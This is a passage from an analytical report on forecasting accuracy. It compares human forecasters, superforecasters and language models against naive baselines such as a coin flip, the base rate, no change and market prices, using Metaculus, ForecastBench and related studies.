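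### Forecasts of quantities

The Metaculus community looks better on questions about quantities, with a skill score of 0.44. When Metaculus resampled the 88 questions, it found less than a 0.1% chance of the community scoring as badly as the flat distribution. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the choice of baseline may.

A flat distribution spreads its probability evenly over the range the question writer chose. If that range is rescaled to 0 to 1, the distribution's CRPS is 0.083 for an outcome in the middle and 0.333 for one at either end. Suppose forecasters must predict how many papers on a topic will appear this year, within an allowed range of 0 to 5,000, and about 1,000 appeared in each of the last three years. Anyone who looks at the earlier figures will easily beat the flat distribution. Comparing forecasters with a persistence or trend baseline would show whether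 they added anything to those figures, but Metaculus's reply included neither baseline.

The results from Dillon's smaller sample are a reason for caution. Only two of 16 numeric questions had outcomes inside the forecasters' middle 50% range, compared with the eight expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Both questions were about the number of papers on a topic, and Dillon thought extrapolating the trend was most of what a forecaster needed to do to answer them.

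Prize money did not obviously improve forecasts of AI progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 of 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. He scored the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed, using a logarithmic rule on which higher is better and a flat distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, gets zero. The average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all quantity questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

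Across all 69 questions he found no bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

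Prieto doubts that all of these measure AI progress. One compute measure covers the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Still, the pattern matters because a forecaster could do well on paper counts and badly on benchmarks, and a single average skill score would hide the difference. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic, with the outcome falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

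### No change and trend extrapolation

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a harder test, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, from June to October 2022. They forecast threats to humanity and spent four months trying to persuade each other, with little effect (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

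The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants with two simple algorithms, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" forecast, but not that it beat the trend.

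The forecasters did poorly overall, but the 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI, so this result doesn't measure their AI forecasts alone. The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. AI benchmarks moved fast, and the forecasters underestimated that change. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, with the Brier penalty if we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no question.

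| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty | Domain experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

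A coin-flip forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 on each question, and a "no change" forecast would have had a score of 1. On the Olympiad question, both groups did far worse than the coin flip and slightly better than "no change".

The Olympiad miss attracted attention because 2.3% is so low, but one miss can't show a lack of skill. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. If someone makes ten independent forecasts of 2.3%, and each is the true probability, there is still a 21% chance that at least one of the events happens. We would need many forecasts of that size to find out whether 2.3% was too low. The question also does little to separate the groups, because the experts' penalty was 0.12 lower, which changes an average over 38 questions by only 0.003. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own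 fields had nearly identical accuracy.

The four AI outcomes together are stronger evidence, since forecasters underestimated progress every time and superforecasters underestimated it by more. But the four outcomes aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

A later group expected fast progress, which mostly happened. The AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The medians and outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error, so we can calculate each median's skill with the starting value as the baseline.

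| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
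| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The median forecast beat "no change" on six of the seven questions, but the last column averages −0.4. Public concern barely changed, so the baseline's error on that question was tiny, which inflated the penalty for the median forecast. The rows are therefore better read one at a time.

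A "no change" baseline was easy to beat in a year of rapid progress, and extrapolating a trend might have done better than the median forecast on some questions. The $4.7 billion starting figure for revenue was out of date, and Epoch AI later put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, which is at the upper end of the growth rates many respondents used, gives $19.2 billion, closer to the outcome than the median forecast. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters fell short on Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate existing trends.

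The survey included three resolved yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three questions resolved Yes. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, which gives a skill score of −0.03 against a coin flip and 0.74 against "no change". The skill score is undefined against the sample base rate of 100%, because that baseline has a Brier score of zero.

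Superforecasters' record on AI therefore comes mainly from the persuasion tournament. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which runs a professional superforecasting service, compares superforecasters with language models rather than scoring superforecasters' predictions about AI progress.

More evidence should come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 but no accuracy scores. One question asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8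 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three medians are therefore certain to beat a "no change" forecast, however far the record rises by the end of the year. If it rises much further, all three will be too low, and a trend baseline could beat them.

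## Do language models beat naive baselines as forecasters?

The better language models usually beat a coin flip, and several have beaten the base rate by a modest margin. The best systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters, but nobody has shown convincingly that any of them beats the market price. Most of the evidence comes from questions about subjects such as elections, share prices, conflicts and sport, and very little concerns AI progress.

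In 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% on yes-or-no questions from a live tournament, according to the review of earlier work in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Foresight Arena* (2026).

### Skill against the base rate

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model received only the question, without search results or a market price, and replied with a probability. To separate forecasting from memory, the researchers separately scored questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Their baseline was the share of those later questions that resolved Yes. The last two columns convert their figures into skill scores.

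| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against base rate | Skill against coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Base rate | 0.216 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

The four Claude models beat a constant forecast of the base rate by a statistically significant margin. Qwen 32B was indistinguishable from that baseline, and Qwen 7B was significantly worse. All six models would have looked skilled against a coin-flip baseline, and the Claude models' skill scores would have roughly doubled.

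Comparing raw Brier scores over time would also have misled readers. The Opus forecasts had a skill score of 0.11 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.10 on later ones, which covered events the model could not have read about. Their raw Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193, but the base rate's score also improved, from 0.233 to 0.215, because the later outcomes were more lopsided. On the later questions, the forecasts' main weakness was in telling likely events from unlikely ones. Resolution was 0.034 and reliability 0.012, so perfect calibration would have raised the skill score only to 0.16.

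Some of the Claude models' skill may come from recognizing types of question, because the baseline pools nine subjects with different base rates. Some may also come from memory, because Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026 and about 480 of its 1,152 "later" questions resolved before then. But Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions both answered, so memory probably didn't help it much.

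Newer models than these now exist, including Opus 4.7, which Li and colleagues used to edit their paper. Among the models tested, newer versions were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. Models that can search for news may perform differently.

Li and colleagues also cite an earlier test with a worse result for the models. Nel (2025), in *Do large language models know what they don't know?*, tested the leading models of the time on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than forecasting the base rate would have.

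### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Most of the evidence on market prices comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, designed it so that models forecast only future events, whose outcomes cannot be in their training data. A new round opens every two weeks, with two types of question:

- Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.
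- Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in with figures from a regularly updated source. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average.

The human comparison dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Newer models have answered different ones, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out the calculation, which amounts to

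adjusted score = BS − γ + average γ

where γ is the difficulty of the question. For market questions on the main leaderboard, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates γ from how all the forecasters did, allowing for how good each of them is.

The superforecasters' record shows why the adjustment matters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that they had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 resolved market questions they had answered, while the market price scored 0.1003 on the same questions. The market's average across all resolved market questions was 0.0769, so without an adjustment the superforecasters would look worse than the market, even though they beat it on those 57. Their adjusted score is 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596.

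The leaderboard then converts the adjusted score into the Brier Index, on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. The superforecasters score 1 − √0.0596 = 75.6%.

The index can change even when nobody's forecasts do. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3% for the superforecasters on market questions, against 75.8% for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6%, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because newly resolved questions had raised the market's average Brier score by 37%, and the formula adds that average to everyone's Brier score.

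An ordinary skill score would be another way to compare people who answered different questions. The institute ran a simulation to see how closely the ranking from each score matched the true ranking. Dominus reports the rank correlations, on which 1 would be perfect:

| Score | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score (comparison with other forecasters) | 0.81 |
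| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

A skill score corrects for much of the difference in question difficulty, but it measures difficulty only by how well one reference forecast did. The reference can do well on a question that every other forecaster finds hard.

The adjustment also favours people who get hard questions, because when the market's squared error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Dominus checked whether this explained the superforecasters' lead over the market and found that correcting for it increased the lead by only 0.0006.

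### Copying the market price

In October 2025 the institute was still using adjusted Brier scores as its headline figures. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. To make these easier to read, it also gave a "distance from baseline" of 68% for superforecasters and 60% for GPT-4.5, which is the skill score against a coin flip (1 − 0.081/0.25 = 0.68 and 1 − 0.101/0.25 = 0.60). The Brier Index is a different measure, on which GPT-4.5's 0.101 becomes 68%, coincidentally the same as the superforecasters' distance from baseline.

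These figures are weak evidence of whether GPT-4.5 could forecast market questions on its own, because its prompt included the market price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half were within half a percentage point of the price. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues point out that copying these prices was not even the best way to copy the market, since they were typically ten days old by the time forecasts were due.

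ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much the price helps their forecasts. The table converts the Brier Index figures that Dominus gives for August 2026 into skill scores. Cassi is a system that searches for news and combines forecasts from several models.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index | Skill against coin flip | Skill against the price shown |
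|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5% | 0.06 | −1.78 |
| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1% | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| The price shown, copied exactly | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Cassi | 76.6% | 0.78 | 0.35 |

When ForecastBench's models are given the market price, their skill against a coin flip rises from almost none to what looks like a lot, but they would have scored even better by copying the price.

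The market price on the day forecasts were due is a harder baseline than the price in the prompt, against which it has a skill score of 0.09. Dominus used this fresher price to test 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. None of the entries was shown the fresher price, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they "were shown". On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the price in the prompt.

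The correction matters because some forecasters will beat any baseline by luck. If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, about 13 would appear significantly better at the 95% level. Only two entries passed even the uncorrected test. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that these two results do not need the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human comparison since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out in July for topping the leaderboard, and the August test reused some of the same scores.

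Fifty-seven questions are also very few for detecting such a small edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a benchmark needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market. For an edge of 0.017, the same formula gives nearly 500. On the 57 questions, the superforecasters had a skill score of 1 − 0.0830/0.1003 = 0.17 against the due-date price. They may well be better than the market, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

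### Parity with human experts

Several early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters relied on backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. Metaculus distrusts these claims in its review *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* because information about the outcome can leak into the model's search results. In one backtest, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions against 0.0952 for a human crowd. It was ahead only after a statistical recalibration that the researchers did not apply to the crowd, and the result did not hold up on other questions. Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers also tested it live against market prices, but 64 questions were too few to tell which was more accurate.

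The claim that drew the most attention was based on live forecasts and came from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The test of equal overall accuracy gave p = 0.41 for Cassi and from 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These p-values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, which could be because the forecasters are equally good or because there are too few data. The institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead, and warned that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

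Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied that the contest had ended two years earlier. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also objected that the institute had not examined whether the leading systems were copying market prices. It had not found models equal to superforecasters in its own client work, though it called the sample small.

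Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the age of the human forecasts is a real weakness. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The complaint about copying also applies to the superforecasters, who saw market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

People who rate models favorably also have a stake in the question. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close.

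Metaculus avoids both of the problems that Good Judgment raised. Its professional forecasters make new forecasts each season, and Metaculus hides those forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It then compares the bots' combined forecast with the professionals'. The results below for the first four seasons come from Metaculus's review, those for the fifth from its report on spring 2026, and those for the last from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

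| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

These are Peer scores between the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals would gain 20 points by giving the actual outcome 70% when the bots gave it 57%. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 70.2% and 70%.

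The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was therefore negligible, although a p-value of 0.935 doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. On the 99 questions they shared in spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer, and professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in spring.

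The result also depends on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the finding of parity applies to the best systems, not to language models in general.

### Why parity does not imply skill over the market

Two forecasters who both copy the market price get equal scores and have zero skill against it. They would also get equal scores if both beat the price by the same amount, so comparing them only with each other doesn't show whether either beats the market.

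According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market but no better. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. If so, an AI system could match the market there and still be less accurate than the superforecasters.

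On ForecastBench, the evidence that Cassi matches the superforecasters is stronger than the evidence that either beats the market. Matching superforecasters matters to someone deciding whether to replace a panel of experts with a cheaper AI system, but someone who can already look up a market price needs to know whether the system improves on it. The Metaculus comparison is useful only for the first decision, because it tests bots against professionals and includes no market price.

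### Results on technology and AI questions

None of these tests reports a skill score for questions about AI progress. AI is one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, and one spring question asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. But Metaculus breaks down the results only by the form of the question. The bots trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numeric ones, though the samples were small. ForecastBench sorts questions by subject when selecting them, but the institute breaks down its parity claim only into market questions and dataset questions. The dataset questions draw mainly on conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia.

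The closest available breakdown is the science and technology category in Li and colleagues' test, with 95 later questions. Opus 4.1 did best, with a Brier score of 0.159, and Qwen 7B did worst, with 0.274. The researchers don't give the category's base rate, so we can't calculate the models' skill from these scores. If half the questions resolved Yes, Opus 4.1's skill score against the base rate was 0.36. If a fifth did, always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.16, and Opus 4.1 had almost no skill.
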